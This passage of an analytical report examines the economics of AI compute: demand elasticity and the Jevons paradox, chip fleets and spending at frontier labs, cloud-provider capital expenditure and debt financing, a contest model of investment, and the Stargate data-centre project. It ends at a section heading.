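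The evidence for the last step of the argument is weaker. Compute per answer has probably risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models on benchmarks costs 3 to 18 times more each year because the models are larger and reason for longer. Serving volume has certainly grown, with OpenRouter's weekly traffic rising from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026. But companies would also want longer reasoning and more users if their models were unique, so neither trend shows that they are competing this way because their models have become alike. The market studies also don't measure whether falling prices have pushed suppliers into building products.

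### Reinvesting the savings

Amodei thought efficiency would raise spending for a different reason. He imagined a model that costs $1 million to train and solves 20% of important coding tasks, one for $10 million that solves 40%, and one for $100 million that solves 60%. If efficiency doubles, the 40% model costs only $5 million. Amodei expected a company to put the $5 million it saved into training a better model, or even to raise its budget, because smarter models are so valuable. He argued that only a company's finances limit how much it spends this way.

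Unlike commoditisation, this doesn't depend on rivals or falling prices. Even a monopolist would reinvest if a better model were worth more than it cost. Amodei offered little evidence that better models are worth more than they cost, beyond companies' continued spending, and his percentages were only an illustration.

Events since then partly support Amodei. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, even as its training methods have become more efficient. But he also predicted that American and Chinese companies would soon apply DeepSeek's methods to models costing billions of dollars. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably cost far less than that to train, so Anthropic seems to have put more of its savings into experiments, serving and other models than into bigger individual training runs.

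Customers have also put their savings into better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price of input tokens on OpenRouter stayed close to $1 per million throughout 2025. Over the same year, the median capability of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on Artificial Analysis' index. Customers could have bought the same capability as before for much less.

### When cheaper models use more compute

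In economics, a rebound is the increase in use that follows a gain in efficiency, and the Jevons paradox is a rebound so large that total consumption rises. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that the paradox applies directly to AI, because cheaper tokens made uses such as real-time translation and bulk document processing affordable. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which discusses using AI to evaluate work, warns against treating the paradox as a law. The model may be only a small part of a task's cost. If a company pays $1 for the model and $9 for someone to check the result, a tenfold fall in the model's price reduces the total from $10 to $9.10, which is unlikely to change the company's plans much.

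The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price:

use ∝ price^−ε

Suppose the price and the compute per token both fall by a factor of k. Use then grows by a factor of k^ε while each token needs only 1/k as much compute, so

change in total compute = k^ε / k = k^(ε − 1)

The table shows what happens when both fall tenfold.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total compute afterwards |
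|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 0.8 | 6.3× | 0.63× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 1× |
| 1.2 | 15.8× | 1.6× |

Total compute rises only if use grows more than tenfold, which requires an elasticity above one. In this example, customers' total spending changes by the same factor as compute, so suppliers' revenue also rises only if the elasticity is above one.

In practice, prices have fallen faster than compute per task. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about three a year to better algorithms, which reduce the number of operations a task needs. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins account for the rest of the fivefold to tenfold fall. Total compute then rises if

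(fall in price)^ε > 3

which requires an elasticity above 0.68 for a fivefold fall in price and above 0.48 for a tenfold fall. Customers' spending still rises only if the elasticity is above one. With an elasticity of 0.8, the world would do more AI computation each year while suppliers earned less from it. A rebound of that size could keep existing chips busy, but it could not pay for growing chip budgets.

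### Measured elasticities

Andrey Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (April 2025) listed the response of demand to price as an open question. The effect of price is hard to isolate because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Demirer and colleagues, including Fradkin, addressed this problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model at different prices. Their preferred estimate of the price elasticity of demand is 1.11, compared with 0.55 without any control for quality.

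An elasticity of 1.11, which would be just high enough for the Jevons paradox, overstates how much the whole market responds to lower prices. When a customer moves to a cheaper seller of the same model, that seller's volume grows without increasing total use. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their result as evidence against the paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, because companies may take years to decide how to use AI.

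Zhang and colleagues compared models while controlling for measured capability, and found a price elasticity of demand of about 0.7. This may be too low, because expensive models can have advantages that benchmarks miss. The estimate also conflicts with ordinary pricing theory. A seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price, despite losing some sales, so a profit-maximising company would already have done so.

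The lowest elasticity estimate, about 0.06, comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, in which a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The estimate is based on a plot of price against use with no adjustment for quality, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if one model became cheaper. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for ordinary cloud computing, including 1.2 for 2013 and more recent figures of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5.

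None of these studies measures the long-run response of total AI use to price, which the Jevons argument depends on. OpenRouter's traffic, which grew almost 14,000-fold in 32 months, gives some idea of how much they leave out. The rate Zhang and colleagues estimate implies that prices at constant quality fell about 27-fold over that time. With an elasticity of 0.7, that would raise use only tenfold. Price alone could explain the growth only if the elasticity were about 2.9, far above any of the estimates.

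Some of the growth came from customers who were new to OpenRouter. However, Google's reported token count across all its products grew at least as fast, so OpenRouter's popularity can't be the whole explanation. Better models probably matter more, because they can do jobs that nobody would have used earlier models for at any price. Low prices also help make such jobs affordable. An agent that uses a hundred million tokens on a task, for example, needs both a capable model and cheap tokens, so the effects of price and capability are hard to separate.

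A few model releases suggest that cheap models can add to total use. Demirer and colleagues found that total traffic on OpenRouter grew after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, in February 2025, and that other popular models did not lose noticeable traffic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more expensive model released the same month, mainly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes at the same time could explain the results.

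### Why the best models still cost more

Customers don't seem to treat AI models as true commodities and switch to the cheapest equivalent. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet they never carried most of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025. Their share rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as popular new closed models arrived. Customers evidently pay for qualities that the benchmarks don't measure, or they don't trust the open models as much.

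*State of AI* found that Claude Sonnet 4 handled more traffic than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though it cost about 13 times as much. An open model priced at only about five cents per million tokens had hardly any users. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a capability advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share of traffic by about 15. A company with a clear lead in capability therefore has little need to cut its price.

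Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most direct test because it was the leading model on OpenRouter when R1 came out. It accounted for more than 80% of customer spending there in early 2025, and Anthropic never changed its price. R1 was far cheaper, but after a month it had not ended Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead. Anthropic released a successor at the end of February, and within a month the older model had lost three-quarters of its share, though competing models also came out in those weeks.

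The newsletter Interconnects AI explains such premiums by arguing that once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task drops enormously, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. OpenRouter's traffic fits this pattern. Its customers mostly use weaker models for translation and role-play, and models close to the frontier for programming, which makes up about half of the traffic.

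The market has also grown fast enough to make up for each model's short life. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the typical leading model still on sale after a year has lost over 90% of its revenue share. But total revenue on OpenRouter grows about twelvefold over the same period, so the model earns only about 8% less than it did soon after launch. OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than that of the largest AI companies, so a model probably loses more of its revenue in the wider market.

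## What AI companies and cloud providers bought in 2024 to 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which pay for the hardware and buildings up front. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI labs share them with older businesses such as advertising. A cloud provider that raises its budget may therefore expect rent from a lab, more advertising revenue or a lead in the race to AGI. Identifying the reason requires knowing who uses the chips, what they use them for and who pays.

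### Who used the chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) updated the figures in September, and the table gives its median estimates in H100-equivalents. Most of the 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

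| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 3.0× |
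| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | | 4.2× |

The total of 6.1 million is 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably in operation. If slow installation meant that only 12 million were running, the share would be about half, but that is probably too high because Google and Meta would also have had fewer working chips. Much of the rest probably went to smaller AI developers, companies serving open-weight models, researchers in fields such as biology and robotics, and the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

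The estimate for OpenAI starts from electricity. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to computing power:

H100-equivalents = megawatts × H100-equivalents per megawatt

A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to match about 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's providers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers, and so estimates about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt at the end of 2025. Because the newer chips do more computation per megawatt, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled each year while its electrical capacity tripled.

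OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on this estimate. The company reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough at the rental prices of the time to pay for about 1.64 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The two methods agree less closely for 2024, when the estimate based on spending is 506,000.

The starting estimate for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, is less reliable because it comes from a memo OpenAI sent to its investors, and OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. About half of that capacity probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver less computing power per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. Anthropic's cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's, though its estimated electrical capacity was about three-quarters as large. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips that Amazon and Google design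 themselves.

Epoch AI had to guess how much of Google's and Meta's fleets went to frontier AI. It guessed about half for Meta. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models and research took 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall, but the true share could be from a third to two-thirds. The data therefore can't show whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute, though OpenAI almost certainly had more than Anthropic.

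### Revenue and contracts in 2026

Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It reached $30 billion by the end of March 2026 and more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by February. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that, since each company reached $1 billion, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold.

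OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. When a cloud provider sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue and the provider's share as a cost. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share as revenue. OpenAI estimated that its own method would have cut Anthropic's $30 billion by about $8 billion. Even with that reduction, Anthropic's revenue would have more than doubled in three months.

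This growth left Anthropic short of chips. In April 2026 it signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of computing capacity, to be delivered over multiple years, and another with the cloud company CoreWeave. In May it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. Anthropic's total cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion. Amodei said that rapid growth had exponentially increased the company's need for computing power, according to a New York Times report quoted by Parekh in the newsletter *AI*.

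Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026.

SpaceX's part in these deals is hard to explain by rivalry alone. xAI had built Colossus to train Grok, and a company that expected everything to depend on reaching AGI first would not normally let a competitor use its data centre. Second Thoughts' essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) suggests that xAI had no good use for Colossus 1. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026. But it kept most of its computing capacity, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents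 still available to its own lab in mid-2026, and it is expanding Colossus 2. It seems to have kept competing while renting out chips that were worth more to other companies.

### Research, training and serving

OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, and less than half for serving customers and the final training runs of released models combined, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Although it was already one of the most popular AI companies, OpenAI mainly used its chips to build later models.

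By 2025, serving took about half of OpenAI's compute. Research and development (R&D), which here includes training, took the other half, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. That is more than twice OpenAI's entire fleet a year earlier. R&D compute therefore grew very quickly even as its share fell, and the growth in serving was in addition to this.

Anthropic used more of its compute for development. It spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, about 60% of it on R&D ($4.1 billion) and 40% on inference ($2.7 billion), according to figures Epoch AI collected from reporting by The Information. These shares are not quite comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic's bill includes the compute that cloud providers use to sell Claude, while Microsoft paid for the compute behind its own sales of OpenAI's models.

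Google does not publish a similar split, but it reports its "Alphabet-level activities" expense, which is mostly for shared AI research. This rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI's R&D expenses in 2025 were $19 billion, including about $8 billion for compute, plus staff and data. Google pays less for the same computing power because it designs many of its own chips, so it could have had as much computing power for research as OpenAI, or more.

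In September 2026 Anthropic published a more detailed measurement in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposed that labs report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and that R&D carried out by AI took about 12%.

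Both percentages exclude compute that serves customers, and one week may not be typical. Still, the 12% shows that some R&D compute now runs finished models that work as researchers. Tadepalli expects a lab in this situation to buy more chips for experiments.

### How much the cloud providers spent

Forecasts of capital expenditure for 2026 range from about $650 billion to $957 billion, mainly because analysts count different companies.

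| Companies counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $359 billion | About $650 billion planned | |
| The same four and Oracle (Epoch AI's trend) | | $770 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| Those five and four Chinese companies (TrendForce) | About $465 billion | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

The market research firm TrendForce expects capital spending to grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It had earlier expected 50% growth in 2027. Its forecast also includes ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. The 2025 figure is calculated from the growth rate. Epoch AI's projection extends past growth. It was close for the first quarter of 2026, predicting $155.1 billion against actual spending of $156.1 billion by the five companies.

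OpenAI and Anthropic account for a growing part of this spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at about $38 billion. If each company reaches 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, together they will have added about 7 to 9 gigawatts in a year, costing roughly $250 billion to $330 billion. That is between a quarter and a third of TrendForce's total for 2026, although the providers spent some of the money in 2025. The rest of that total pays for other customers, the providers' own AI and ordinary cloud business.

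### Higher prices and payments in advance

The computing power that providers buy has grown less than their spending would suggest. If spending grows by a factor of 2.06 in 2026 and performance per dollar improves by its recent trend of 1.49, new computing power should grow about 3.1-fold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts the actual trend at about 2.5-fold a year, roughly a fifth below that. The comparison is crude because the 2.5 is an average since 2024 and TrendForce's spending total includes buildings and other equipment, but higher prices and advance payments would both produce such a gap.

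Memory is one reason for higher prices. High-bandwidth memory made up 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 and 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. If the cost of the other components per chip had stayed constant, memory costs per chip would have risen 57% and total component costs 30%. Part of that increase is due to newer chips having more memory, but supply is also tight. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use more than half of the world's memory manufacturing in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

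Renting chips has become more expensive too. Epoch AI estimates that hourly rents rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Prices may have risen much more for buyers who need chips quickly. Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about $11.50 per chip-hour, while long contracts for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips cost $3.30 to $3.96 an hour in August 2025. Google's contract may cover more than the chips, so the real price difference could be smaller. Still, part of the growth in the labs' compute spending must come from higher prices for the same computing power.

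Some capital expenditure also pays for computing power that does not exist yet. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that the spending planned for 2026 includes data-centre leases and power contracts for future capacity. A provider may pay for land, power and buildings a year or two before any chips run there. These payments depend on the demand the company expects when the site opens, so they reflect its forecasts more than a contract for chips that customers will use next month does.

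### Who provides the money

For years the largest cloud companies paid for data centres out of the profits from their other businesses. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the capital expenditure of the five American companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to spend more than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027. It does not expect a recovery until 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). The companies cover the gap by borrowing, selling shares and signing leases, sometimes through separate companies set up for a single project.

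Anthropic's expansion shows how such a deal works. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI traced nearly that amount in loans that other companies had taken out to build it. AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, borrows money to buy Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the loans with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can sell the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of any remaining loss.

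| Loan | Amount | Interest rate | Backed by Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Lenders wanted 2.75 percentage points more for the B loan than for A2, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise accounts for only part of that difference, because A2 lenders are also repaid first.

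The data centres that will hold the chips have a similar arrangement. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and supply them to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack cannot pay. Google supports Anthropic, one of its main competitors in AI models, because it profits when Anthropic uses Google's chips.

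If Anthropic develops AGI, shareholders could become enormously rich, but an A2 lender still gets 5.75%. Lenders therefore need to believe that Anthropic will have enough revenue to pay its rent for five years, or that Broadcom will pay instead. They arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so they were relying on expected customers as well as existing ones. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom and Google would lose chip sales just when they had to pay for these promises.

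Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same financing structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. But lenders made the loans before AI shares fell sharply that autumn, and they may be more cautious with later borrowers.

### The risks of buying too little or too much

On an earnings call in July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and that Alphabet could put surplus infrastructure to other uses. On the podcast Access in September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but thought it would be worse to build too slowly and be unprepared if superintelligence arrived early.

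Google's leaders had seen ChatGPT as an existential threat to its search business, so they had reason to invest even if AGI never came. Zuckerberg was also competing for researchers, and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

Amodei was more worried about buying too much. In December 2025 he complained about "players who are YOLO-ing" (taking reckless risks), and in February 2026 he said that Anthropic was "spending somewhat less than some of the other players". Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic had underestimated demand and would suffer for it.

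Events in 2026 support both sides. Anthropic ran short of computing power, suffered frequent outages and tightened its usage limits, while OpenAI had already secured far more capacity. Second Thoughts also reports that Anthropic's attempts to free up chips accidentally made its coding tool worse at least three times. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of the year, and it rented more chips from SpaceX at a high price. Bloomberg, as summarised by Axios, reported that OpenAI's heavy spending had made its shares harder to sell. Buying too little cost Anthropic money and made its service less reliable, but the company stayed at the frontier. There has been no equivalent test of buying too much, because demand has exceeded supply.

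### A simple investment contest

Economists use contests to study spending by rivals who want the same prize. Suppose that n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, and that each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If firm i spends x and all the firms together spend X, then

expected profit = V × x/X − x

Another dollar improves the firm's chance of winning, but by less and less as its spending grows. The firm should stop when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar to its expected prize:

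V × (X − x)/X² = 1

Equal firms all make the same choice, so X = nx. Putting that into the equation gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

and total spending of (n − 1)V/n.

| Number of firms | Spending by each | Total spending | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.25V |
| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.11V |
| 5 | 0.16V | 0.80V | 0.04V |

When two firms compete for a $1 trillion prize, each spends $250 billion, has an even chance of winning and expects a profit of $250 billion. If both spent $150 billion, their chances would be the same and each would expect $350 billion. But a firm that cuts its budget to $150 billion while its rival stays at $250 billion lowers its chance of winning to 37.5% and its expected profit to $225 billion. Rivals can therefore keep spending at the same level even though they would all prefer to cut together.

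The contest may also explain why better chips have not led to smaller budgets. If every firm gets twice as much computing power per dollar, their relative positions and best budgets stay the same, and each firm gets twice the compute.

But rivalry alone does not make spending grow every year. In the model, budgets stay constant unless the value of the prize or the number of firms changes. Going from two firms to five gives a one-time increase of 60% in total spending. After that, spending can grow 70% a year only if firms value the prize 70% more each year. They might, if models keep improving or AGI seems closer. In that case, the growth comes from firms' rising expectations about AI, which rivalry turns into spending.

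Pichai's point about other uses for surplus infrastructure fits easily into the model. If a firm can recover a fraction s of its spending whether it wins or loses, each dollar really costs it 1 − s, and the best budget becomes

x = (n − 1)V / (n²(1 − s))

If firms can recover half of what they spend, each spends twice as much. Five firms would then spend a total of 1.6 times the value of the prize, though their net losses would still be 0.8 times its value. SpaceX's rental income suggests that a firm can recover a lot while chips are scarce. In a slump, many firms would try to rent out spare chips at the same time, so each would recover a smaller share of its spending.

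The model simplifies a great deal. It assumes one winner, although competitors have usually matched new AI models within months, and a short lead is worth much less than a permanent one. It leaves out the income that chips earn from customers in the meantime. Firms in the model choose only once, while real firms start from different positions, face borrowing limits and react to each other over many years. The model also treats the prize as certain, so a firm with no rivals would win it by spending almost nothing, which makes no sense for a technology that nobody has yet built. Finally, it assumes a fixed price for compute. If all the firms bid for the same scarce chips, some of the extra spending goes to chip and memory makers and buys no additional compute.

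The model also cannot prove that a contest is taking place, because any level of spending fits it unless there is a separate estimate of what firms expect to win. If five equal firms spend a total of $957 billion in a year, the model implies a prize of about $1.2 trillion, and doubling the spending doubles the implied prize.

### Present customers and hopes of AGI

The accounts of a company like Anthropic can separate the compute that serves customers from the compute that builds future models. In 2025 Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion on inference. The remaining $1.8 billion, before staff and other costs, would have covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on R&D compute. Investors funded the shortfall in the hope of future income.

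A year later, in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Its annualised revenue had already passed $47 billion in May. Unless revenue fell over the summer, customers were by then paying enough to cover all of its compute, including compute for R&D, though not necessarily all of its other costs. This does not show why Anthropic bought the compute, because a company can use its customers' payments to pursue AGI.

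The industry-wide share can only be estimated roughly, but perhaps a fifth of the world's AI compute was used directly to build the next frontier models at the end of 2025. If all five frontier developers used half of their compute for R&D, as OpenAI did in 2025, that was about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the 16 million in operation. With Anthropic's R&D share of 60%, it was 23%. Most of the remaining compute ran AI for current users or supported businesses that have little to do with AGI. Meta, for instance, uses about half of its fleet for recommender systems, which help it sell more than $200 billion of advertising a year.

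That fifth understates how much the hope of AGI matters to purchases, because it counts only chips already running, and companies may also be paying for sites they will need only if AI becomes far more capable. But it also overstates AGI's role, because labs need R&D to keep their present customers, who soon leave a model that falls behind.

Chip rents offer some evidence about current demand, because companies rent chips for work they want done now, while they might buy them for what they could earn in 2029. H100s have been on the market for about four years, and Second Thoughts reports that their rents began to rise steeply in 2026 after falling for years. Rising rents, like the gap Epoch AI found between the demand for tokens and the supply, would be hard to explain if most companies were buying chips only in the hope of distant profits. Labs also rent chips for experiments, so some of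 the extra demand may have come from the race to build better models.

AI companies' mix of motives for buying compute has probably changed since 2024. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power that year and used most of it for experiments, so it was buying mainly to develop future models. Much of the rush to buy capacity in 2026 followed a surge in paying customers. If revenue stopped growing, it would become clearer how much R&D spending is motivated by AGI. A company that wanted only to sell better products would have reason to cut its research budget, while one that expected a decisive advantage from AGI might keep spending as long as investors let it.

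## Stargate and the US government's race policy

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Donald Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House with the leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. He called it "the largest AI infrastructure project in history", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025). OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that would invest $500 billion in data centres for OpenAI over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The partners promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to strengthen national security.

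Stargate's first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi. The US government was not one of them, so if competition with China has added to American compute, it has done so mainly by changing what private companies buy or by making it easier for them to build.

### What Stargate had built by late 2026

Months after the announcement, the joint venture had neither built a data centre nor signed a contract for one, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI instead agreed to pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year for computing capacity. By early 2026 the venture still had no staff, three people involved told The Information (The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*). The partners could not agree on who would control the sites. OpenAI now describes Stargate as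 an "umbrella" for its compute strategy, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

However, the data centres are real. The table combines the April survey in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) with its later estimates for individual sites.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Planned H100-equivalents | Expected completion |
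|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1.0 million | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | 3.6 million | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 2.5 million | End of 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | 5.1 million | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | 2.6 million | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | 2.9 million | Late 2028 |
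| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under 0.3 million | Unknown |

Abilene is the only site known to be running. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two began operating around 1 November. With all eight running, the site would have 824 megawatts for its computers and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, at a cost of $31.2 billion. Epoch AI inferred the November date from how long the earlier buildings took, so the date could be wrong. In April, Epoch AI had to halve its estimate of the capacity then running at Abilene, according to its *Changelog*.

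The seven sites would cost roughly $250 billion, half the sum announced. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* puts the Shackelford campus at $53.0 billion for 1.4 gigawatts of computers, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* puts the Milam campus at $32.5 billion for 857 megawatts. Like Abilene, both cost about $38 billion per gigawatt. The $250 billion total applies that rate to the roughly 6.5 gigawatts the seven sites should have for computers, after subtracting the power for cooling and other equipment.

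OpenAI added a much larger site in August 2026, when it leased about 8 gigawatts of capacity in Pike County, Ohio, for 20 years. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost another $300 billion. Nelson, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*, cites a New York Times figure of up to $500 billion. The Ohio site takes OpenAI's plans past the original $500 billion, but its first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and construction will continue until 2032.

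### Who pays

OpenAI will rent the Ohio site, as it does nearly all its computing capacity. According to OpenAI (2026), the SoftBank subsidiary SB Energy will build and own the data centre, and OpenAI will start paying for each part only when it becomes available, using revenue and money raised from investors.

Nvidia takes much of the risk. It is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy and supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia will cover a loss of up to $105 billion if OpenAI drops the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* stresses that Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent. Nvidia has a commercial reason to take this risk, because the site will use only Nvidia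 chips.

SoftBank is exposed to OpenAI in several ways. Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* reports that SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and taken out a $10 billion loan with safeguards tied to its OpenAI shares. It is also building data centres that need OpenAI as a tenant. If OpenAI's business failed, SoftBank could lose both its investment and its rent.

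### From a proposed Manhattan Project to the Genesis Mission

Two months before Stargate was announced, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much larger role for the state. In its 2024 annual report, it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give their supplies its highest priority rating. The plan would have made the government a major buyer of compute.

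The Trump administration described AI as a race but left companies to buy most of the compute. *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. Its infrastructure chapter calls for faster environmental reviews, data centres on federal land, more power and more electricians. An executive order issued the same day offered help with permits and finance to data-centre projects that involve at least $500 million of investment or need more than 100 megawatts.

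In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up science, not to build AGI before anyone else. The order, which provided no new money, directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform where researchers could train scientific models and run AI agents.

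The department does buy some large machines. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and investment from Nvidia and Oracle. If those chips match Abilene's, Solstice will have about 255,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of Abilene's total.

### What the government supplies

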